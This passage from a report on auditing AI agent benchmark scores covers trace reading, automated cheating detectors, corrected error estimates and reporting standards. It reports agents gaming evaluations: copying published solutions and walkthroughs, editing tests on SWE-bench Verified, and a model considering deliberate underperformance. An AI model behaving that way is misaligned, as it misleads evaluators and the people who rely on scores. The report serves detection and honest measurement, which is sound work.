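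The rubric covered only failures, so it could not identify invalid passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%). The correct result on those tasks is an unchanged database, for instance when a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A pass on one of them shows that the agent made no forbidden change, but an agent that crashed before its first reply would also pass. If many of these tasks are among the 25 that remained, auditing the passes could lower the 40.0% figure.

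CVE-Bench's maintainers repaired their tasks instead of removing them. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that the fixes closed off shortcuts and that agents' success rates fell. Repairing tasks keeps the mix much closer to the original than removing them would, which makes the change in score easier to interpret.

### An audit from sample to label

An audit starts with a written definition of the fault. In the worked example, a pass could be invalid if the agent took the answer from a source the task's designers meant to withhold, or if the submission doesn't meet the task's requirements. A failure could be wrong if the submission does meet them. A failure caused by a broken tool fits neither definition, and the evaluator has to repair the tool and rerun that trial.

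The purpose of an audit determines which errors matter most. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. Such deletions are rare and easy for a person to confirm, so a search for them should above all avoid missing cases. An audit meant to correct a score must control both missed cases and false alarms, because each biases the result.

Before writing detailed rules, the auditor should read some traces. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) suggest looking at passing trials with unusually few steps, trials that ended near a limit, tasks with very mixed results, and easy tasks failed by an agent that passes harder ones. In their example, models did unexpectedly badly on security puzzles, and reading the low-scoring traces showed that some had declined to continue. A search for words such as "sorry" and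 "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently. Dubois and colleagues had filtered out incomplete runs before reading, but an auditor checking a score should keep them.

Reading suspicious traces helps find faults but can't show how common they are. To estimate that, the auditor randomly samples a fixed number of passes and a fixed number of failures, which ensures enough of both. Rarer faults require larger samples. A random sample of 30 passes will contain no invalid ones about 4% of the time if 10% of passes are invalid, but 74% of the time if 1% are. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* likewise warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour.

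The auditor turns the definition into a rubric, a series of questions that leads to a label, and revises it on some of the traces. People then label traces that were not used in the revision. They should work independently and without seeing any automated label, so that their disagreements reveal unclear rules. The auditor also needs these human labels to measure the errors of an automated reader.

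Finally, the auditor counts how often each label occurs among passes and among failures. Guessing was common on Cybench but never produced a pass, so the pass rate needs no correction for it. If agents pass 60% of the trials in which they search the web and 40% of the others, the difference doesn't show that searching helps, because agents may search more on easy factual tasks. Testing whether it helps would require running the same tasks with and without web access.

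### Correcting the 54%

In the worked example, the auditor reads 30 of the 108 passes and 30 of the 92 failures. Three of the passes are invalid, and two of the failures should have passed. The corrected rate keeps 27/30 of the passes and adds 2/30 of the failures:

0.54 × 27/30 + 0.46 × 2/30 = 51.7%

Reading only 60 traces adds a standard error of

√( 0.54² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 30 + 0.46² × 0.067 × 0.933 / 30 ) ≈ 3.6 points

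This formula treats the 60 traces as a sample from an unlimited supply. Because they are a large share of the 200, the added error for these particular trials is nearer 3.1 points. Reading 60 passes and 60 failures would lower it to about 1.7, and reading all 200 would leave only the readers' own mistakes. Combining the audit's error with the chance variation between trials raises the standard error for benchmark accuracy from 2.3 points to about 4, and for generalized accuracy from 6.4 to about 7.

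The correction of 2.3 points is smaller than its own standard error, so the audit shows that some grades are wrong, but not that 54% is too high. The exact 95% interval for the share of invalid passes runs from 2% to 27%, or from the three already found to about 29 of the 108 passes. At the upper end, invalid passes alone would lower the score by 14 points.

Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 30 passes as independent, while faults mostly belong to tasks and so can recur across passes on the same task. In τ-bench Airline, two tasks had the same date error, which every agent that attempted them encountered. A random sample of 30 passes from the worked example would come from only about 20 different tasks. If a faulty task always produces invalid passes, the auditor has about 20 observations, and finding 2 faulty tasks among 20 gives an interval of 1% to 32%.

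One remedy is to read one randomly chosen pass from each of the 30 tasks with at least one pass, and to weight each finding by its task's number of passes. When a trace reveals a faulty task, the auditor should also read that task's other trials to help repair it, but should leave those extra readings out of the estimate from the random sample.

Correcting pass^5 requires a verdict on every trial of a task. If the three invalid passes came from three tasks that the agent seemed to pass every time, pass^5 would fall from 30% to 22.5%, and the unread traces might lower it further. An auditor checking pass^5 should draw tasks at random and read all five trials of each.

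The 51.7% figure counts invalid passes as failures, which is METR's standard rule for cheating. CAISI suggests that evaluators may discard such trials when they are rare, but should have the scoring system fail them automatically when they are common. Discarding them here would raise the figure to 54.6%, because it amounts to assuming that the agent would have passed those trials at the same rate as the rest.

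### How often automated readers are wrong

People can read 60 traces but not 60,000, so evaluators use language models to read large sets. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which three models each receive a rubric, the trace, the original grade and the intended solution. Each model gives a confidence from 1 to 10 and the message numbers where a person can check its finding. CAISI counts a case if the average confidence is at least 5. In early versions, CAISI deliberately made the models oversensitive, because people can dismiss a false alarm but may never see a case that the models missed. Giving the models the intended solution made them considerably more reliable.

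An auditor can estimate an automated reader's errors by comparing its output with human labels. *Recall* is the share of real cases that the reader flags, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are right. Shao and colleagues tested their reader, HackDetect, on 53 hand-labelled traces from Frontier Science, a benchmark from OpenAI. It flagged 29 of the 38 traces in which the agent had copied the solution from its source, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent had worked out the answer, so its recall was 76% and its precision was 94%. These figures exclude the other three traces, in which the agent used no tools and answered from memory. HackDetect also matched every human label on 21 traces from another benchmark, but a perfect score on so few traces is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 84%.

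The 94% precision doesn't carry over to other data, because most traces in that sample were invalid, which left few chances for false alarms. If 10% of the worked example's 108 passes are invalid and the reader has the same error rates, it will flag about 24 of them and be right about only 8. The auditor can still use the reader to save work by having people check all 24 flagged passes and a random 30 of the other 84. With those 54 checks, the passes would contribute a standard error of about 1.3 points, compared with 2.2 points if people checked 54 passes drawn at random.

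Where people can't check every flag, the auditor can correct the overall share:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

Here the false alarm rate is the share of sound traces that the reader flags, which is 2/12 for HackDetect. On Frontier Science, HackDetect flagged 331 of 494 passing traces, or 67%, which the formula corrects to 84%. The corrected figure is rough because the false alarm rate is based on only 12 traces. Either figure is large enough to change what the benchmark measures. The 494 passes came from 960 trials, a success rate of 51%, and counting the 331 flagged passes as failures would lower it to 17%.

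Shao and colleagues found shares of misleading passes from 0% to 67% in their traces from 15 benchmarks. For five benchmarks, they had selected suspicious traces in advance, so those rates don't estimate the rate for the whole benchmark. SWE-bench Verified was one of the five, so its 21.7% doesn't conflict with CAISI's much lower shares of all logs. The definitions also differ. Shao and colleagues count a pass as misleading even if the agent used a permitted web search, as long as the search replaced the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

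Simpler detectors apply fixed rules instead of a language model. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, tested several on agents that solved school arithmetic problems with a calculator. The calculator gave a wrong value in 15% of calls, and the researchers knew which ones. One detector labelled a trace "verified" if the agent repeated a calculation. A human reviewer agreed with the detector on 67 of 81 traces, or 83%.

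That agreement is weak evidence that the detector works, because the reviewer found real verification in only 6 of the 81 traces. Labeling every trace "not verified" would have been right 75 times. The detector labeled 16 traces "verified" and was right about 4. It was wrong about the other 12 because it counted any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.29.

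A better rule might not have solved the problem, because no detector can be accurate about a category that its human judges don't agree on. Two annotators who saw none of the existing labels agreed on 30 of 40 randomly chosen traces, which also gives a kappa of 0.29. They agreed on all 40 about whether the final answer was correct. People seem to have had no shared idea of what counts as verification in a trace.

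Adeniji and colleagues also show why the labels should come from fresh traces. A detector for whether a calculator error affected the answer matched 14 of 18 human judgments. After they revised the detector's rule, it matched all 18, but they treat this result as an upper bound because the same traces had prompted the revision. How the traces were chosen and the reviewer's access to the automated labels may also have affected the agreement.

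A second experiment, with chemistry questions, produced many failures that the agent did not cause. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored 52% across all trials, but 97% on the trials that the server handled properly. In the others, the server failed to recognise the model's tool calls. The 97% may be somewhat too high, because the fault occurred when the model requested several lookups at once, which it would do more often on complicated questions.

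### Objections to reading traces

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that better benchmarks would make trace reading unnecessary. They reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents more capable. On Cybench, CAISI found only o3 and GPT-5 retrieving published answers, and both were newer and more capable than most of the models it had tested. So a benchmark may stop being sound as agents improve. Good design does help. The grader for SWE-bench Verified restores the original tests before scoring, so the models that CAISI caught editing them gained nothing. CAISI has since decided to run its coding evaluations offline, but it learned which gaps its own benchmarks had by reading traces.

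An agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded, but the outcome is not all that matters. A programmer whose agent finds a published repair for a bug has a working repair. But a benchmark is supposed to predict how the agent will do elsewhere, and next month's bugs will have no published repairs to find. Kirgis and colleagues therefore ask whether the agent would still succeed after a small change in the scaffold or the environment. Outcomes also don't show harm done along the way, since two trials can end in the same result after very different actions.

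The hardest objection to answer is that automated readers bring back the errors they were meant to remove, at considerable expense. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished trace is much easier than carrying out the task. They also argue that reading a few traces closely is worth more than running extra trials, but they don't measure this. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. HackDetect's flags were useful on Frontier Science, but the "verified" label was nearly worthless. An automated reader's judgements, like the grades they replace, are unchecked until an auditor compares them with human labels. The comparison shows which judgements are useful and lets the auditor correct for known errors, provided that people can agree on what they are labelling.

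### What the agent wrote and why it acted

Many traces include the model's written reasoning, but this may not fully explain its actions. In one of Adeniji and colleagues' examples, the calculator returns 29 where the correct value is 30, and the agent continues with 30 without repeating the calculation or mentioning an error. Their detector classified between 10% and 85% of the calculator errors it could follow as replaced in this way, depending on the model. These shares are approximate, because the detector's precision was 75–87% and its recall 50–71%. The trace shows that the agent didn't use the wrong value, but not whether it noticed the error or had worked out the answer without the tool. Some providers also don't return all of a model's reasoning, so the explanation may be in text the auditor can't see.

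An agent's reasoning can also describe something it never does, as when o3 considered underperforming and then answered honestly. An auditor correcting a score should therefore rely on what the agent opened, what it submitted and what the grader credited. HackDetect follows this principle, so a pass stands if the agent reads a hidden file but doesn't use it in the submission.

The evaluator can correct the figure without knowing the agent's motive, because a copied answer makes a pass invalid whether or not the agent understood that copying was forbidden. To investigate intent, the evaluator could run new trials that explicitly forbid the shortcut and see how often the agent still takes it.

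## Writing the report so that others can check it

The evaluator in the worked example now has a score of 54%, two standard errors, a record of 220 started trials and an audit of 60 traces. Readers see only what the evaluator publishes, which is often just the score.

### The minimum statement

A reader needs eight things to interpret a score and begin checking it: the quantity it estimates, the numbers of tasks and trials, the summary used, the standard error and its method, the counting rules, the exclusions, the result of the trace audit, and the location of the records. All eight fit into one paragraph for the worked example. Its names, versions, limits and data are invented.

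> Agent X (model M, scaffold S 2.1, temperature 1, one hour per trial) passed 54% of its trials on the 40 software issues in version 1.2 of the benchmark (108 of 200, with five trials per issue). This score is the average of the 40 pass rates. Its standard error for these 40 issues is 2.3 points (95% interval 49–59%), calculated from the variation between trials of the same issue. The standard error for other issues that the same team would have selected from the same projects by the same procedure is 6.4 points (95% interval 41–67%), calculated from the spread of the pass rates. Time-outs and refusals count as failures. Infrastructure errors stopped 20 trials, and each was rerun once. The score excludes only those 20 first attempts. Twelve reruns also crashed and count as failures; if all 12 had passed, the score would be 60%. Human readers checked 30 random passes and 30 random failures,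 and found that three of the passes were invalid and two of the failures should have been passes. Correcting for these errors gives a score of 51.7%, with a standard error of about 4 points for these 40 issues. The plan, the record of all 220 started trials and the traces are at [address]. The record's hash dates from the day the trials ended.

A company that saw only "54%" might expect the agent to repair about half of next month's issues. With the full statement, it would know that the rate could be 41% or 67%, that this range applies only to issues like the ones this team selected, and that network errors may have lowered the rate by up to 6 points. If the company needs an agent that succeeds every time, the statement should also give pass^5, which is 30% with a standard error of 7.3 points for new tasks.

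A results table has no room for all this. A short form such as "54% (40 tasks × 5 trials, SE 6.4 for new tasks)" fits in a cell and can link to the rest.

The name of the benchmark is rarely enough to identify the tasks. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) trace a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH to a much narrower result, which the company Artificial Analysis reported for the "advanced-math" part of MATH-500.

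One objection is that the statement is another form to fill in. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have not widely adopted documentation of this kind, and they automatically extract what they can from existing sources. Software can take most of the numbers in the statement from the per-trial record, but a person still has to state the target, justify the exclusions and carry out the audit.

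### What current guidance recommends

The most relevant official guidance, AI 800-2, is still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers language models and agents, and one of its three parts is about analysing and reporting results. Adoption is voluntary. The International Network's guide, published in July, still cites the January draft.

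Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes several of the reporting practices. The draft distinguishes between variation due to sampling a model's replies and variation due to the choice of test items, which matches the two standard errors in the statement above. It suggests that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and recommends qualifying claims.

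The commenters think this is too weak for agents. The draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while they want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and reports to include each task's variance across runs. They also want claims to depend on the intended use, since an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. The comment draws on research by some of the people who wrote the paper by Kirgis and colleagues, so the two are not independent endorsements of publishing traces.

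The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Two of the document's recommendations apply directly to the statement. Evaluators should document every change they make while tuning a protocol, with the reason and the effect on the results, and should validate automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample.

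But the document does not cover how to interpret results. For agents, it refers readers to three other publications and the NIST draft, whose practices are optional.

As the International Network points out, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects evaluators to show that their results are reproducible and that they are valid both internally and externally (Safety and Security chapter, Appendix 3). For agents, a workable reading of reproducibility is that new trials should give an average compatible with the original one. Checking this requires the original standard error and settings.

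*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes disclosure principles for all kinds of evaluation and describes them as consistent with the NIST draft and the Network's document. NIST has since published further drafts. One, from July 2026, offers templates for public documentation of AI systems. Another, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (November 2026), is about uplift, the extent to which an AI system improves what people can do.

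### What published results leave out

Reuel and colleagues combined public evaluation results into one database covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They report 101,843 results in the abstract and 101,955 in the main text. The difference is harmless, but a reader can't resolve it without the records.

They first checked for the settings needed to rerun an evaluation. The required fields were the temperature and the maximum reply length and, for agents, also the software that ran the evaluation, its plan and its limits. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required field. Entries for agent benchmarks always lacked the plan and the limits. Even an entry with every required field could lack items in the minimum statement, because none of the five fields records the number of trials or the standard error.

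Developers disclosed less about their own models than outside parties did. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both a developer and an outside party had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic fields needed for a rerun, and the outside parties' entries contained only 16.6% of them.

The benchmarks were just as poorly documented. The median benchmark had information for the equivalent of three fields in a 28-field scheme (10.7%). Every entry had a score, but none had a link to a preregistered plan.

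These figures probably overstate how much evaluators leave unpublished. The database draws on leaderboards, converted logs and user contributions, so it may count a temperature setting as missing when the developer published it only in a PDF. But a reader comparing scores on a leaderboard still won't see that setting.

A second source would help, but 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had only one. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). This threshold doesn't account for chance. If it means 5 percentage points, two honestly reported single runs of the worked example's agent would exceed it about 40% of the time, because the example has only 40 tasks. On a 500-task benchmark with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs would exceed it only 2% of the time. Without the number of tasks and trials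 behind each score, readers can't tell how much of the 51.9% is due to chance and how much is real disagreement.

Careful researchers leave things out too. The corrected τ-bench Airline result by Kirgis and colleagues, an average pass^5 of 40.0%, comes from a paper that argues for better evidence behind scores. Its main text contains about half of the minimum statement:

| Item | What the main text gives |
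|---|---|
| Target | "Capability", without saying whether on these tasks or similar ones |
| Tasks and trials | 25 of the 50 tasks; trials per task appear only as a symbol in a formula |
| Summary | pass^5 with the unbiased formula, averaged over 13 agents |
| Standard error and method | None in the text |
| Counting rules | None for crashes or time-outs |
| Exclusions | 25 tasks, with the reasons in three groups |
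| Trace audit | Two judging models, then a check of every task by hand |
| Records | The logging software, but no location for the logs |

The most serious gap is the missing standard error. The Princeton comment mentions five runs per task in the group's research on reliability. If these results also use five runs per task, a single agent with a pass^5 of 40% on 25 tasks has a standard error of about 10 points for new tasks. Because all 13 agents attempted the same 25 tasks, averaging over them reduces this error less than averaging over independent task samples would. The exclusions and the audit, which most reports lack, are thorough.

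### The costs of publishing traces

Kirgis and colleagues report that SWE-bench Pro, like SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, has begun to release logs with its scores. Entrants can still withhold unflattering logs unless a benchmark requires them for every entry. Kirgis and colleagues want release to be the default for new models and benchmarks. They think it isn't yet because reading logs well takes time and money, and few people hold evaluators to account for skipping it.

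Evaluators also have good reasons to keep some traces private. A trace of a successful trial contains the task and a working answer. Once it is online, later models may train on it, and an agent with web access may look it up. CAISI searched its Cybench logs and found agents looking up published walkthroughs.

One way round this is for the owner of the tests to run them. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see. It begins with models that process images and text, on tasks from quantum science, genomics and public safety. Running the tests this way keeps the answers secret, but outsiders have to trust the owner's grader.

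Personal data is a problem for only some benchmarks. The customers in τ-bench are invented, so publishing their conversations harms nobody. An agent working in a company's mailbox records real names and messages, and one that browses the live web may pick up personal details that nobody intended to collect.

Developers may also regard their prompts, tools and models' reasoning as trade secrets. Removing these from the traces weakens the audit, because an auditor who can't see the agent's complete instructions often can't tell whether a shortcut broke them. A trace of a successful cyberattack may show readers how to repeat it, and redacting enough to prevent that would remove most of what an auditor needs.

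Storage is the least convincing objection. The invented record lists 412,000 tokens per trial, so at roughly four characters per token, the 200 traces take up about 330 megabytes before compression. A study with 60,000 trials of that length would need about 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

### Forms of access to traces

Most of these drawbacks come from releasing the traces and submissions. A table with the task number, trial number, ending and outcome of each trial contains no answers, prompts or personal data. Anyone can use it to recompute the average, pass^5 and both standard errors, and to compare the agent with another agent, task by task. Evaluators should release at least this table. The forms of access below differ in what they add to it.

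| Access | What an outsider can verify | What the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Table of outcomes only | The arithmetic, the standard errors and the exclusions | Every grade |
| All traces now | The grades and the audit as well | That no other runs exist |
| All traces later | The same, but only after release | Every grade until then |
| Random sample of traces | The approximate share of wrong grades | The grades of the other trials |
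| Independent auditor | Who the auditor was and what they could see | The auditor's findings |

Delayed release suits a benchmark that its maintainers will soon retire, because leaked answers do no harm after it is retired. It helps little with personal data or instructions for attacks, which may still be sensitive a year later. By then, many readers will also have made their decision, and the agent may have a successor.

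Encrypting the traces is better than only delaying their release. If the evaluator publishes the encrypted traces with the score and releases the key later, nobody can alter the traces in between without readers noticing. The evaluator can instead publish the key immediately, as a password beside the file. This lets people read the traces and keeps out most automatic collectors of training data, but it won't stop a person from reposting the contents.

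Checking a random sample of trials takes little work, but the evaluator shouldn't choose the sample. The evaluator should first publish a hash of the complete record, and an outsider should then draw the trial numbers. Suppose someone raised the worked example's score from 49% to 54% by recording ten failures as passes. A random sample of 30 of the 200 trials would have an 81% chance of including at least one false pass. Drawing all 30 from the 108 recorded passes would raise that chance to 97%. The outsider would still have to regrade the sampled submissions to recognise a false pass.

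The same 30 traces give only a rough estimate of a low rate of invalid passes, so a sample is more useful for deterring fabrication than for correcting a score.

An independent auditor can read everything, including the prompts and the dangerous traces, so an independent audit is the only acceptable option for some security evaluations. But the public gets only the auditor's account. *Audit Cards* (2025) therefore proposes that reports describe the auditor's identity, the scope, methodology, access to resources, process integrity and review mechanisms. Most of the evaluation reports it examined left out details such as the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and their level and type of access to the models.

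METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol, a kind of detail these reports lack. An auditor that the developer pays and can stop from publishing may still do careful work, but readers need to know about the arrangement.

For most agent benchmarks, it seems best to publish the table of outcomes and a random sample of traces drawn by an outsider, and to give an auditor access to the remaining traces. Releasing all the traces is simpler when the customers are fictional and the tasks are harmless, provided the maintainers can replace tasks whose answers leak. Kirgis and colleagues likewise recommend anonymising traces and giving independent evaluators controlled access where full release would do harm.

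### Reading a score with something missing

A score of "54%" without a denominator could be 7 passes in 13 trials. An exact 95% interval for that result runs from 25% to 81%, and that doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

A score's decimals can sometimes help readers check it. If "54.0%" is a simple share of passes, there were at least 50 trials, since no smaller number gives a share that rounds to 54.0%. A reader who knows the benchmark's size can also check whether the score is possible. One complete run of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks always gives a multiple of 0.2 points. A score of 63.5% can't come from such a run, so the evaluator must have averaged several runs, dropped some tasks or graded differently. Bjarnason and colleagues' 63.5% for Devstral-2 is an average of ten runs.

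If the numbers of tasks and trials are there but the interval is not, the reader can work out how large the standard error could be. For a score s on M independent tasks with N independent trials each, it is at most about

√( s(1 − s) / M ) for new tasks

√( s(1 − s) / (M × N) ) for the same tasks

In the worked example, these ceilings are 7.9 and 3.5 points, and the actual standard errors are 6.4 and 2.3. The second formula is the pooled calculation, which works as a ceiling here because it never understates the standard error for benchmark accuracy. The first ceiling fails if the tasks come in families, because that could raise the example's standard error for new tasks to 8.8 points.

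The ceilings also help when comparing agents. If two agents each ran once on the same 500 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of at most about 3.2 points, unless each agent tends to succeed where the other fails. A gap of more than about 6 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

Calculations like these cannot make up for missing records. The ceilings are calculated as if every grade were correct, but Shao and colleagues found that up to 67% of the passes they examined on a benchmark were misleading. Without records, a reader knows only that the evaluator reports 54%, and can judge that figure only by the evaluator's reputation and interests and by whether anyone else has obtained a similar score.

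An unsupported score can be enough for a small decision. A programmer who reviews every change might reasonably try an agent because of one, then record how it does on 40 of their own issues. But an unsupported score is not enough for a claim that an agent can't carry out a dangerous task, because a low score might reflect refusals or a broken tool, and outsiders can't rule that out without the traces.
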